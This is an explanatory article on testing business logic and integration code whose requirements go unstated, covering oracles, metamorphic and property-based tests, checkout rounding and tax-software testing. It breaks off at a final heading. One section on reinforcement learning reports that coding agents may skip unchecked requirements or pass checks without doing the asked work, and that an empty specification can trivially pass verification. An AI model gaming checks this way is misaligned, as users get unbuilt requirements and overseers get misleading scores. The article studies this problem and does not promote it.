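# Business logic and integration code whose correctness is defined by unstated requirements

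## What makes application code correct

Business logic is the code that carries out an organisation's own rules, such as what a customer pays, who may approve a payment, and which claims qualify. Integration code connects separate services or programs and translates between them, for example when a shop's website passes an order to a payment company. Both are correct when they do what their owners want, but owners seldom write all of it down. An *unstated requirement* is behaviour that the owner expects but the request does not mention. A program that fails to meet one is wrong, even if it passes every test its developers thought of.

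Requests for changes usually reach programmers as tickets, short entries in a team's task list. Arshad Tanveer, a vice president at the consultancy Bounteous, gives an example in an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times. A regulated financial-services firm wants its advisors to be able to reverse, or refund, fees it has charged clients. The ticket's only guidance is that the feature should "work like the old one". The product owner who knew the old one has left, and there is no documentation.

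The ticket doesn't say which fees qualify, when a supervisor must approve, which authorisation checks apply, what the firm must keep for its auditors, or what should happen when a service that the reversal depends on fails halfway. A coding agent (an AI model that reads and edits files and runs programs by itself to finish a programming task) can write the reversal, update the ledger and generate tests within minutes without resolving any of these questions. The tests may well pass, since the reversal also runs without a supervisor's approval. Tanveer argues that experienced engineers used to settle such questions as they worked, from memory and from conversations with the product team, whereas an agent's guesses go straight into the code. He offers no data for this, but requests with such gaps are easy to reproduce. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a set of test tasks for coding agents, has 100 jobs with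 deliberately incomplete first requests, all based on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork that paid at least $4,000 each. In its illustrative commission, one missing fact is which cancellations qualify for a refund.

### Oracles, and checks that do without one

To test the reversal code, a tester runs it on a case, say a $35 late fee from early March, and compares the output with the right answer. Testers call the source of that answer an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term for any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of making that distinction for a given input. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing software agents, traces the problem to 1982 work by Elaine Weyuker, who called the affected programs "non-testable". Barr and colleagues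 point out that researchers have spent decades on generating test inputs automatically. None of those advances supplies the expected outputs.

Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 dealt with formal specifications used as oracles, and 245 with oracles that testers derive from other sources, such as an earlier version of the system. The fee-reversal ticket has no specification, so "work like the old one" in effect makes the old version the oracle. This is a reasonable choice, and regression testing, in which developers check that a change has not broken existing functions, rests on the same assumption. If the old console still runs, the team can put a thousand cases through both versions and compare the results. But the comparison counts the old version's mistakes as correct, and it misleads wherever the firm has since changed its rules. Someone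 must know where the rules have changed so that the new rule can override the old output there.

Without an oracle, testers fall back on *oracle-free properties*, which are rules they can check the output against without knowing the right output. One example is "The client never gets back more than the fee." This is also a *structural property*, meaning it limits only the form or range of the result.

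A *metamorphic relation* links the outputs of two or more related inputs. *Gimitest* gives the general form, for a program P and inputs x and y:

rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

When a program's inputs are related in a known way, its outputs may have to be related in a known way too. In an example from Barr and colleagues, a tester may not know the value of e^0.3 or of e^−0.3, but their product must be 1, so a program whose results give any other product (rounding aside) is faulty. The relation need not be arithmetical; researchers have tested web search engines by checking that the results of related queries are consistent with each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online edition of the 1998 report that proposed the method, describes how to use such relations to build new tests from ones the program has already passed.

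For fee reversals, a tester could change only the client's name and expect the same decision. The rule that a larger fee never needs less approval than a smaller one is already a guess about the firm's policy, even though it looks just as safe. The 1998 report says the method generally requires knowledge of the problem domain, and in practice people work out most relations by hand.

In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes a property once, and a tool generates many inputs, often hundreds or thousands, and reports any that break it. This finds violations that a handful of hand-picked cases would miss, but it cannot expose a wrong program that satisfies the property on every input.

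A check can make two kinds of error. A *wrong acceptance* occurs when it accepts incorrect behaviour, and a *wrong rejection* occurs when it rejects correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues call what is actually correct the ground truth, which nobody can fully know except in trivial cases. A well-chosen property produces no wrong rejections. For example, every correct reversal stays within the fee, so a check for that property never rejects a correct one. Its weakness is that it also accepts incorrect reversals that stay within the fee.

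### Sorting, where two properties are enough

For some problems that weakness disappears. In a typical example from research on proving programs correct, the 2026 paper *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* specifies a sorting program by requiring that the result have the same elements as the input and be in order. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the order condition alone would accept 1, 1, 1 or an empty list, and the same-elements condition alone would accept the unsorted input. Together they allow only 1, 2, 3. They also allow only one result for a list of any length, because the smallest item has to come first, the smallest of the rest second, and so on. The same-elements condition has to count repeats, so that a list with two 7s comes back with two 7s. Both conditions follow from the meaning of "sort", so nobody has to ask the owner of the list what the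 program should do.

Even sorting can have unstated requirements. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language in which an AI model turns specifications into working code. The model must show that the items have a total order before the system accepts that sorting them has a single result. Integers have a total order, but client records compared only by surname do not, so two clients named Smith can appear in either order and both lists pass. If the owner expects the older account first, that requirement is missing from the specification.

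*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) calls a check "partial" if it accepts every correct output but also some wrong ones. Its example is a function that should find the largest number in a list, where the only condition checked is that the answer is in the list. A program that returns the smallest number passes. The missing condition, that no number in the list is larger than the answer, is obvious because it is part of what "largest" means.

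The same repair fails for the fee reversal. One program might reverse any fee on request, while another reverses only late fees under $50 and requires a supervisor's approval for those above $25. Neither returns more than the client paid, both can keep the ledger in balance, and neither depends on the client's name. These properties therefore cannot distinguish the two programs, just as they cannot distinguish certain price rules at a checkout. Nor can the $50 limit be derived from the meaning of "reversal".

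*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether the properties specified for a programming puzzle are too loose. It takes an input whose intended output is known and uses property-based testing to search for a different output that also satisfies the specification. If it finds one, the specification allows a wrong result. The tool needs the intended output, which is easy to get for a puzzle, but the team doesn't have it for the fee reversal.

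### Programs that serve a human activity

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at Imperial College, made a similar distinction in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), which divided programs into three types. A specification completely defines what an S-type program must do. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), a summary of the article, lists his examples: finding the lowest common multiple of two integers, and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A P-type program addresses a precise problem that can only be solved approximately in practice, such as chess, where nobody can search the full tree of possible games. An E-type program mechanises a human or societal activity, such as business administration, inventory management or stock trading. Lehman later dropped the P-type because he concluded that P-type programs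 could be classified as either S-type or E-type.

The remaining types differ in how they are judged. In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, Lehman and Ramil (2001) judge an S-type program only by its specification; any property the specification omits is a "don't care". An E-type program is acceptable or not depending on the results it delivers to its users and other stakeholders, so proof has a limited role. Such a program may be "formally correct but useless", as Lehman put it (quoted in the blog commentary *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, 2020). An E-type program that violates its specification may still serve people well enough.

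*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a small case in which a team built a grading system with AI assistance. On the third day the team had a report for students to use in grade-review meetings. The report met its specification exactly and passed its tests, but it was wrong, because the acceptance criteria called for a checkbox per grading criterion when people needed feedback they could read. The paper distinguishes requirements that a team can know in advance, such as legal compliance, from those it discovers only by running the software. Most of the gaps in the fee-reversal ticket look like the first kind, and someone in the compliance department could probably fill them in an afternoon, but the team will probably have to run the software to learn how advisors want the screen to behave.

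E-type requirements also change, because people's habits and expectations shift once they use a program, and so does the world around them. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) simulates this with 61 tasks that grow over two to eight stages. Of the 147 groups of requirements added after the first stage, 42 follow a direction that earlier requests supported, and the other 105 do not. Because the researchers constructed the stages, the proportion is not an estimate for software in general, but it does limit how much of those tasks even a perfect reader of the first request could have built.

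Lehman held that an E-type system can always be split until every module can have its own specification. Lehman and Ramil recommend doing this because a precise assignment leaves programmers less room for assumptions. Those assumptions become properties of the program, generally without being documented. Once the firm has written "late fees under $50 qualify", the eligibility module is nearly as easy to test as a sorting routine. Somebody still has to choose the $50 limit and revise it when the policy changes.

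### Stated, implied and incidental behaviour

When requirements are not written down, a programmer has to work out from the ticket what is compulsory. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well tests grade coding agents, divides behaviour into three classes. *Stated* behaviour is what the request says, such as that an advisor can reverse a fee. *Implied* behaviour is what the request expects a reader to infer from its words and from the documented behaviour of the existing software. In a regulated firm, for example, a reader could fairly infer that an advisor without the right permissions cannot reverse a fee. *Incidental* behaviour is what one solution happens to do without being asked, such as the exact wording of the old console's confirmation message. A new program must have the stated and implied behaviour but can differ in the rest. Read literally, a request to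 "work like the old one" would make the wording compulsory too. Hardly any owner means that, but a newcomer cannot tell which of the old behaviours the owner wants kept.

Implied behaviour causes most of the disputes because it depends on the reader as well as the text. People leave out what they think anyone would infer. Yao and colleagues define A as the implied behaviour that the requester intends, and R as the part of A that a given reader can infer. The requester considers the remainder, A \ R, compulsory, but the reader cannot distinguish it from incidental behaviour. This remainder may be empty for an engineer with ten years at the firm, but it may contain the whole approval policy for an agent that starts with only the ticket and the code.

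### Why the check matters in training

Many coding agents learn through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a programming task, usually several times, and an automatic check, most often a set of tests, gives each attempt a numerical score called the *reward*, which might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats. The model learns only those of the owner's wishes that the check measures. If no test covers supervisor approval, a fee reversal earns the same reward with or without the approval step, so training gives the agent no reason to include it. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents may skip requirements they do recognise for this reason. *Building to the Test* (2026) similarly concludes that when agents can run the checker while they work,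 a passing score does not mean that they built what the user asked for. In the extreme case, any program passes the check. *SpecRL* (2026) describes this danger for models that learn to write formal specifications, where an empty specification always passes verification but carries no information. Tests can also reject correct code by enforcing requirements nobody stated. A test that required the old confirmation message would fail a correct fee reversal, and so train the agent away from it.

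## A checkout price calculation

A shop asks its developers to give members 15% off at the checkout and to let customers use a 10.00 coupon. A member with a coupon buys three items at 19.99 each. Ignoring tax for now, the total is 59.97. If the program takes off the coupon first, 49.97 remains, and 15% off that gives 42.47. If it takes off the percentage first, 50.97 remains, and the coupon brings the price down to 40.97.

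Write S for the value of the basket, p for the percentage and c for the coupon. The customer then pays

coupon first: (S − c)(1 − p)

percentage first: S(1 − p) − c

and the gap between them is p × c, here 15% of 10.00, or 1.50. Neither calculation contains a mistake. An owner who thinks of the coupon as a kind of money would take it off last, like a gift card, while an owner who thinks of it as a price cut might take it off first. The request fits both, and the developers have to pick one whether or not they notice the choice.

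Rounding causes a smaller difference. Without the coupon, the order gets only the 15% discount, and 20% tax is added to the discounted price. A program that rounds per item takes 15% off 19.99, which leaves 16.9915, and rounds that to 16.99. The tax on it, 3.398, becomes 3.40, so each item costs 20.39 and the three cost 61.17. A program that rounds per order takes 9.00 off the 59.97, adds tax of 10.19 to the remaining 50.97, and charges 61.16. The discounted total is 50.97 in both programs, so the extra cent comes entirely from the tax, which is 10.20 when rounded per item and 10.19 when rounded per order.

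### Four checks that every version passes

For a price, four oracle-free properties come to mind quickly:

- The total is never negative.
- The total is never higher than it would be for the same basket without discounts.
- A discount of 0% leaves the total as it was.
- The total does not depend on the order in which the customer added the items.

The two coupon programs and the two tax programs pass all four checks on every basket a testing tool could generate. The coupon programs do need a line that stops the price at zero, because a 10.00 coupon on a 5.00 basket would otherwise give a negative total. If that line were missing, the first check would fail within seconds, and such checks are good at catching this kind of mistake. Both formulas only subtract from S, so the total cannot exceed S. When p is zero, both reduce to S − c. S is a sum, so the order of the items doesn't affect it.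 Rounding doesn't change these results, because it never makes the smaller of two amounts larger than the other.

Some absurd programs also pass all four checks, such as a checkout that charges full price to customers without a discount and nothing to customers with one.

Properties like these rule out some programs that would be wrong for every shop, but they can't choose among programs that would each be right for some shop. Suppose the request leaves open k yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the coupon comes before the percentage, and the properties hold whichever way each decision goes. Then 2ᵏ programs pass (1,024 for ten decisions), and a reward built on these checks would score them all the same. Testing more baskets doesn't reduce that number, but each time the owner settles one of the decisions, it halves.

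The count is rough, partly because some decisions come up only after another has gone a certain way. For example, a shop that rounds per item has to spread the 10.00 coupon over three items, and since 10.00 does not split evenly into whole cents, somebody has to decide where the extra cent goes. Two of the programs may also charge the same for most baskets.

Still, software that many shops share has to offer these decisions as settings. According to Adobe's manual page *Tax configuration settings*, the owner of a shop on the Adobe Commerce platform can compute tax on the unit price, the line or the whole order. The owner also chooses whether tax applies to the price before or after the discount, and whether the discount applies to prices with or without tax. Those three settings alone allow twelve combinations. Taxing the price before the discount instead of after it would raise the tax on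 the example basket to 11.99 and the total by 1.80 to 62.96.

Elastic Path's *Calculate cart and order totals* describes two methods for another shop platform. One applies promotional discounts after tax and rounds each unit, while the other applies them before tax and rounds each line. According to the web agency Savvy, a WooCommerce shop owner can choose whether multiple coupons each apply to the original price or apply one after another, so coupons of 15% and 10% take off either 25% or 23.5%. On these platforms, somebody at the shop can view and change the settings, but a checkout that an agent writes from a two-line request may have no such settings.

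### Asking for a total instead of a rule

An owner who couldn't list the rules may still recognise the right total for a given order. That one total can rule out many programs at once, but only if the programs give different totals for that order. *Line-item discount calculation vs subtotal discount (Croatian standard)*, a feature request by Granat on WooCommerce's site that was still open in January 2026, gives the example of ten items at 3.04 with 10% off. The table compares that order with the basket of three, for three ways of rounding.

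| Where the program rounds | Three at 19.99, 15% off, 20% tax | Ten at 3.04, 10% off, no tax |
|---|---|---|
| Each item, after the discount and again after tax | 61.17 | 27.40 |
| The order, after the discount and again after tax | 61.16 | 27.36 |
| The order, once at the very end | 61.17 | 27.36 |

If the owner confirms 61.17 for the basket of three, two of the programs could still be correct, and the other order is needed to tell them apart. Neither order would provide any information about the coupon.

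Granat accepts that both totals are mathematically correct, but says the total should be 27.40 under Croatian accounting practice. Her invoices come from separate software, so the customer sees one total at the checkout and another on the invoice. For her shop, the program is wrong by four cents, and no general rule about prices would have exposed the error.

A stricter property would still depend on the owner's decision about coupon policy. Two rules sound reasonable: adding a 10.00 coupon lowers the total by 10.00, as long as the basket is worth that much, and adding a 15% discount lowers the total by 15%. The percentage-first program satisfies the coupon rule, since the coupon lowers the price from 50.97 to 40.97. It breaks the percentage rule, because the discount lowers the price from 49.97 to 40.97, which is 18%. The coupon-first program satisfies the percentage rule but breaks the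 coupon rule, because the coupon takes off only 8.50. No program can satisfy both rules when both discounts apply, because that would require p × c to be zero. Whoever writes either rule into a test therefore sets the shop's coupon policy, and may think they are only writing down common sense.

### Properties that reject what the owner wants

A plausible property can also be false. Suppose the shop gives 10% off all orders of 50.00 or more. Fifty items at 1.00 then cost 45.00, while forty-nine cost 49.00. A test that checks that "buying more never costs less" would fail, but this would be a wrong rejection because the program does what the owner asked for.

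The tester could repair the rule by comparing only orders on the same side of 50.00, but would need to know the threshold, which the owner sets. The test failure doesn't show whether the behavior is a bug or an intended promotion. It may still be useful, because an owner who sees the two prices side by side might decide that the discount should apply only to the part of an order above 50.00.

Even one of the four safe-looking checks can fail this way. Suppose the shop ships free when the price after discounts is at least 50.00, and otherwise charges 5.95. A basket worth 52.00 ships free. With 10% off, the goods cost 46.80 and shipping is charged, so the customer pays 52.75, more than without the discount. Some owners would want that changed and others would not mind, but the check rejects the program in either case.

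The same problem arises when AI models write the properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 read 100 popular Python packages, inferred properties, tested them and reported what failed. The researchers prompted the agent to test only properties that the code explicitly claims to have, and it produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers graded a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Even these experienced reviewers, with the code in front of them, often disagreed at first about what counted as a bug. Their agreement before discussion was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

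One of the agent's properties was that a function for computing the date of Easter should return a Sunday, but for the Julian calendar it sometimes returned another day. The maintainers said this was intended because the calendars differ, but agreed that it was confusing. The agent also expected a class named LookupDict, built on Python's dictionary type, to behave like a dictionary, though a maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was never meant to. Maaz and colleagues call this limit "intent ambiguity" and expect developers who know their own code to deal with it.

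Good documentation seems to help. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran a lightly adapted version of the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. For 78% of the tests, the property came straight from the documentation. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 matched bugs others had reported independently. Maintainers had answered 68 of the other 136 and rejected only 3. Most of the bugs were wrong results that a test could catch only with a documented property. These programs have long public manuals, though, while the people who asked for the checkout wrote two lines. For tax returns, the written law can partly replace a manual, but no law sets whether a coupon is applied before a member discount.

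### Kinds of property

How many bugs a property can catch depends partly on its kind. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) describes five kinds. John Hughes, who co-created QuickCheck, the tool that popularized property-based testing, wrote the guide because developers who try the method often can't think of properties to write.

A *validity* property requires every result to be well formed. For a checkout, that might mean a non-negative amount in whole cents. A *postcondition* relates the result of one call to its inputs, for example by requiring the total to be at most the sum of the list prices. A *metamorphic* property compares related calls, such as two calls with the same items in a different order.

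An *inductive* property relates the result for a larger input to the result for a smaller one. With a starting case, a set of these can define the answer completely. "An empty basket costs nothing, and each added item raises the total by its own discounted price with tax" would define the total for the example without a coupon, once it is clear how to round an item. It would also commit the shop to rounding per item, and it would be false for any shop with a 50.00 threshold. Finally, a *model-based* property compares the program with a reference calculation, a simpler second implementation that serves as the oracle.

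Hughes tried these out on a binary search tree, which stores values under keys and keeps the keys in order. He wrote eight faulty versions of it. The validity properties missed five of the eight, and Hughes points out that they would all pass if every operation returned an empty tree. Each fault broke at least one postcondition, one metamorphic property and one model-based property. The model-based properties were the quickest, needing 5.8 random tests on average to expose a fault, against 56 for metamorphic properties and 77 for postconditions.

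False properties turned up here too. Hughes first wrote that inserting two entries in either order gives the same tree. This failed when both entries had the same key, because the later value replaces the earlier one. After he allowed for that, it failed again, because insertion order can change the tree's shape without changing its contents. He could fix both failures himself because he knew what the tree was for. He could also have told the tool to skip entries with equal keys, but properties weakened this way missed faults that the full versions caught.

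One of Hughes's eight faults resembles the coupon problem. When a program merges two trees that hold different values under the same key, it has to keep one value. Hughes found that writing the property forced him to specify which, and he chose the value from the left-hand tree. The eighth faulty version doesn't always keep that value. The merged tree is still correctly ordered, so it passes a validity check, and the behaviour is a fault only because Hughes had made that choice. A programmer can usually make such a choice for a data structure, but the person writing a test for a checkout often has no authority to.

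### VirtusLab's two trials

The software consultancy VirtusLab tried both kinds of check on pricing code. It gave an AI agent the specification of a module that calculates order totals with discounts and value-added tax, and asked it to write the module and its tests. The agent wrote ten example tests, which ran 90% of the module's lines but missed both of its bugs.

One bug was that the program rounded the discount rate to two decimal places before using it. A rate of 15% is unaffected, but 12.5% can become 13%, which takes 7.80 off the basket of three instead of 7.50. The agent's tests used rates such as 10%, 20% and 50%, so they never exposed the bug. The other bug was that the program always rounded the tax down instead of to the nearest cent. This doesn't affect the basket of three, because its tax of 10.194 rounds down anyway. With two items the tax is 6.796, and the customer is charged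 6.79 instead of 6.80.

VirtusLab then wrote eight properties and used a tool to test them on random orders, with prices up to 10,000, up to 1,000 units, discounts up to 50% and tax up to 30%. Six properties were structural, for example that the total is not negative and that the discount is no larger than the subtotal. The faulty code passed all six, as expected, since a total that is a cent too low can still satisfy them. The other two properties compared the result with a reference calculation and caught both bugs.

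A second trial, on a promotion engine, looks better for properties. The engine had rules for combining promotions, minimum order values and discounts for certain categories. Sixteen example tests ran every line of the code but found none of its three bugs, while eight properties found all three. Each bug came from promotions that broke a business rule when combined, and the example tests had tried each promotion on its own.

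For example, suppose the shop's rule is that promotions together never take off more than 30%. Separate tests of a 20% promotion and a 15% promotion both pass. Promotions can be combined in many ways, and a tool that generates random combinations will soon try these two together and find a customer getting 35% off. But the 30% limit is the shop's own, so somebody must state it before a tester can turn it into a property. VirtusLab's account doesn't list the eight properties, so some of them may have been comparisons with a reference here too.

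VirtusLab, a consultancy that sells testing services built on this approach, ran these trials on two modules with five bugs between them, which is too few to show how often structural properties miss pricing bugs. Its accounts also differ on who wrote the example tests for the pricing module. According to the case study, the AI agent wrote them, but VirtusLab's documentation page *Property-based tests* describes them as hand-written. The explanation for the misses doesn't depend on the sample, since anyone can check that both faulty calculations stay within the limits.

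### Where a reference calculation gets its answers

VirtusLab advises writing at least one comparison with a reference for every critical formula. This is sensible, but the check then needs an oracle, because someone has to choose the rounding rule before the reference can be written. VirtusLab's reference multiplies price by quantity, rounds the discount to the nearest cent, subtracts it, rounds the tax to the nearest cent and adds it. For the basket of three, this gives 61.16. A checkout that rounds per item charges 61.17 and would fail the comparison, even if the shop's owner wants per-item rounding.

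The law settles only part of this. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5* requires sellers to compute sales tax to the third decimal place and round up when that digit is greater than 4, so a program that always rounds down breaks the rule. But sellers may compute the tax per item or per invoice, so both 10.20 and 10.19 would be acceptable amounts of tax on the example basket.

Michigan also let sellers choose. Its tax acts fixed the rounding digit but didn't specify whether to round by item or by invoice. The Michigan Department of Treasury's *Internal Policy Directive 2004-5* (2004) concluded from this omission and the department's past practice that sellers could do either. In the European Union, the Court of Justice has left the rounding of value-added tax to the member states within some general principles, as *Opinion of Advocate General Sharpston* (2008) noted. A developer can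 look up the national rule where there is one, but has to ask the seller where the law leaves the choice to them.

Hughes raises a different objection to reference calculations. To test a function that reverses a list, a developer could write a second function that predicts the reversed list, but this would duplicate the first. It would take as much work to write and would probably repeat the developer's misunderstandings. Hughes advises, "Avoid replicating your code in your tests." He still recommends model-based properties, because a good model is much simpler than the program. For example, he models the search tree as a plain sorted list. Where the model would be nearly as complicated as the program, or too similar to it, he suggests writing many metamorphic properties instead.

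A price formula is already about as simple as it can be, so its reference implementation tends to be the same formula written again. VirtusLab's trial shows that this can still be worth doing. Both of its bugs were mistakes in implementing a rule, and a second, careful version is unlikely to repeat them. But comparing the versions won't catch a misreading of the rule. If a developer wrongly believes that the coupon is applied first, both versions will apply it first and give the same price for every basket.

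The risk grows when one AI model writes both the program and the reference. VirtusLab warns in its marketing piece *Independent Validation for AI-Generated Code* that agents can produce code and tests from the same assumptions. Research on *N-version programming*, in which several independently written versions of a program vote on each result, gives some idea of how large the problem is. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve mostly older models. The solutions failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Voting among five versions brought 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one model had written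 all five.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with agents in place of student programmers. The agents had to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The study ran 48 versions on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake that many agents made, but some came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two agree in exact arithmetic but can differ when the program compares numbers with a tolerance for rounding. A checkout specification that doesn't say whether to round per item or per order is ambiguous in the same way. Voting still reduced failures, from an average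 of 387 inputs for single versions to 131 for groups of three.

Both experiments had a right answer for every input, so the researchers could count shared mistakes. The coupon request doesn't define the right answer, so two versions that make the same assumption both look correct. The developers learn more when the versions disagree. If one charges 42.47 for the basket and another charges 40.97, the developers know to ask the owner which price is right.

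## Tax preparation software

Congress and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, publish the rules for US income tax, which bind every filer and aren't set by individual businesses. Tax software is therefore a good candidate for checks that need no expected answer, if such checks can work well anywhere in business logic. A tester can look up whether a couple qualifies for a credit, but working out the couple's correct tax is much harder.

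### Why there is no ready oracle

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) puts the tax statutes at over 2,600 pages, and at nearly 9,000 with the regulations, rulings and clarifications. In the tax code, 97% of references point to other parts of the code, so one line of a return can depend on many provisions. Getting a single return right takes accounting and legal expertise, and testers can't easily use real returns because they are private. The law also contains gaps, loopholes and ambiguous language, according to *Holding tax software accountable* (2024), a University of Colorado Boulder article about this research. The filer bears the risk, since the US Tax Court held in 2013 that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against accuracy penalties.

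Experts can be paid to build an oracle, a source of correct answers to test software against. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which measures how well AI models calculate returns, uses test cases from the software company Column Tax. Under its strict standard, a return is correct only if every evaluated line matches the expected value exactly. Human experts created the cases and a conventional tax program verifies them, but a team writing new tax software doesn't have a finished program to compare against.

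### Comparing two taxpayers

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used metamorphic relations instead. They justify this by legal precedent, arguing that because US courts are supposed to decide similar cases alike, a program should treat similar taxpayers alike. They took their relations from IRS forms and instructions, with help from tax experts. A typical relation specifies how the refund should change when one detail about a taxpayer changes. For example, a blind taxpayer must get at least as large a refund as an otherwise identical sighted taxpayer, because blindness raises the standard deduction, a fixed amount that filers can subtract from their income before tax.

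Another relation concerns the earned income tax credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. For 2020, the researchers set the income limit for married couples filing jointly at $56,844. A couple above the limit cannot have the credit, so claiming it must not change their refund. Write F for the refund the program computes, x for a couple that enters a credit, and y for the same couple with no credit entered:

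income above $56,844, and x and y differ only in the credit ⟹ F(x) = F(y)

Suppose the couple has an income of $60,000 and the program computes a refund of $1,200 without the credit. The tester enters a credit of $2,000 and runs the program again. The program passes if the refund is still $1,200 and fails if it is $3,200, because the couple is not eligible for the credit.

The researchers wrote 16 relations like this, covering age and disability, the earned income credit, the child credit, education credits and itemised deductions (specific expenses a filer can subtract instead of the standard deduction). Two compare four taxpayers. One of these requires an education credit to be worth at least as much to a couple earning up to $160,000 as to a couple earning between $160,000 and $180,000.

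### Failures in OpenTaxSolver

The researchers tested the versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free open-source program, for tax years 2018 to 2021. For each relation, their tool generated random taxpayers for 15 minutes, producing about 15,000 to 38,000 test cases, and counted differences of more than a dollar from the expected outcome as failures. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed all 15 relations that applied to them. The 2020 version failed 7 of the 16, and the 2021 version failed 6. The table shows the share of test cases that failed for each relation with at least one failure.

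| Relation | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Married, filing separately: claiming the earned income credit changes nothing | 82% | none, under a new rule |
| Filing jointly, income over the limit: claiming the earned income credit changes nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Married, filing separately: claiming an education credit changes nothing | 80% | 94% |
| Filing jointly, income of $180,000 or more: claiming an education credit changes nothing | 99.9% | 99.8% |
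| Filing jointly, income up to $160,000: a larger education credit never lowers the refund | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Medical expenses up to 7.5% of income change nothing | 0.04% | 20% |
| Filing jointly: itemising more than the standard deduction never lowers the refund | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The large failures mostly involve people who are not entitled to a credit because they either are married and file separately or earn too much. Income limits are easy to get wrong because the IRS revises them. The limit for the earned income credit rose from $54,884 in 2018 to $57,414 in 2021. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues attribute the rare failures in the two refund comparisons to rounding when a refund is close to zero. They suspect that the medical-expense failures began when the 2020 version first let users choose whether to itemise, and that the update let some people deduct expenses they weren't eligible to.

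The first row changed because the law made couples filing separately eligible for the earned income credit in 2021. Behaviour that had been wrong in 2020 therefore became correct without anyone fixing the program.

Whether all the large failures are bugs depends on what the program is for. In these tests, the filer enters the credit as a number. The IRS's guidance sets out who may claim a credit, but the public tax rules do not require a program to stop someone who claims it wrongly. The earlier versions passed the same tests, which supports the researchers' view that the developers had failed to update something. Still, a developer who sees the program as a calculator for a paper form could argue that checking eligibility is the filer's job.

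### Errors on both sides of a relation

A relation only compares the program's outputs with each other. Let T be the right refund and e the program's error, so that F = T + e for each taxpayer. Then

F(x) − F(y) = [T(x) − T(y)] + [e(x) − e(y)]

If the two errors are equal, they cancel. In the earlier example, the couple's correct refund might be $1,500. The program's refund would then be $300 too low both with and without the credit, so the program would pass.

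This can easily happen after an annual update. The standard deduction for joint filers was $24,800 in 2020 and $25,100 in 2021. A 2021 program that still used the old figure would overstate a couple's taxable income by $300 and, in the 12% bracket, their tax by $36. The error would be the same whether or not one spouse was blind, so the blindness relation would not expose it.

Another of the 16 relations could detect the outdated deduction. It requires that couples who itemise no more than the standard deduction never get a larger refund than they would by taking the standard deduction. In the faulty program, a couple that itemised $25,000 would get $24 more than one that took the outdated $24,800, so the test would fail. To catch the fault, the random search would have to pick an amount between $24,800 and $25,100, and the tester must have copied the new $25,100 figure from the IRS into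 the relation. As testers add more figures from the law, their relations come closer to a reference calculation.

Relations without such numbers can miss even a completely wrong tax schedule. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, consider a single person with $20,000 of taxable income. The first $11,600 is taxed at 10% and the rest at 12%, so the tax is $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12% to everything charges $2,400. It still charges more to people who earn more, so it passes the relation "higher income never means lower tax". (That relation can itself be false, like "buying more never costs less" at the checkout: the earned income credit at first grows with earnings, so a low earner's tax after credits can fall.)

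A test of tax software can compare rates of change among three or more related taxpayers. For a single filer in 2021, the marginal rate rose from 12% to 22% at $40,525 of taxable income. The test computes the tax at $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. A correct program adds 12 cents of tax per dollar between the first two incomes, and about 17.8 cents per dollar between the first and the third. The test requires the second figure to be larger, so a program that applies 12% to all income fails because both figures are 12 cents.

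The same idea works for credits. The American Opportunity Tax Credit covers all of a student's first $2,000 of expenses and a quarter of the next $2,000. In an example from the study, a program reduced the tax by $1,200 when expenses rose from $1,000 to $2,000, and by another $1,200 when they rose to $3,000. The program would have passed a check that more expenses never raise the tax, but comparing the two reductions exposed the error.

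Some wrong programs pass even these tests. A program that charged everyone an extra $100 would pass because the extra charge doesn't affect any rate of change. A program that used 30% above $40,525 instead of 22% would also pass, because it would add about 22.4 cents per dollar over the wider range, which is still more than 12. The relations are also easy to get wrong. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues print a formula that they describe as rejecting flat taxes, but it requires two rates of change to differ by less than 0.12. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal, so the faulty program passes. The three-income test does not have this flaw.

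### Models that write tax code and its tests

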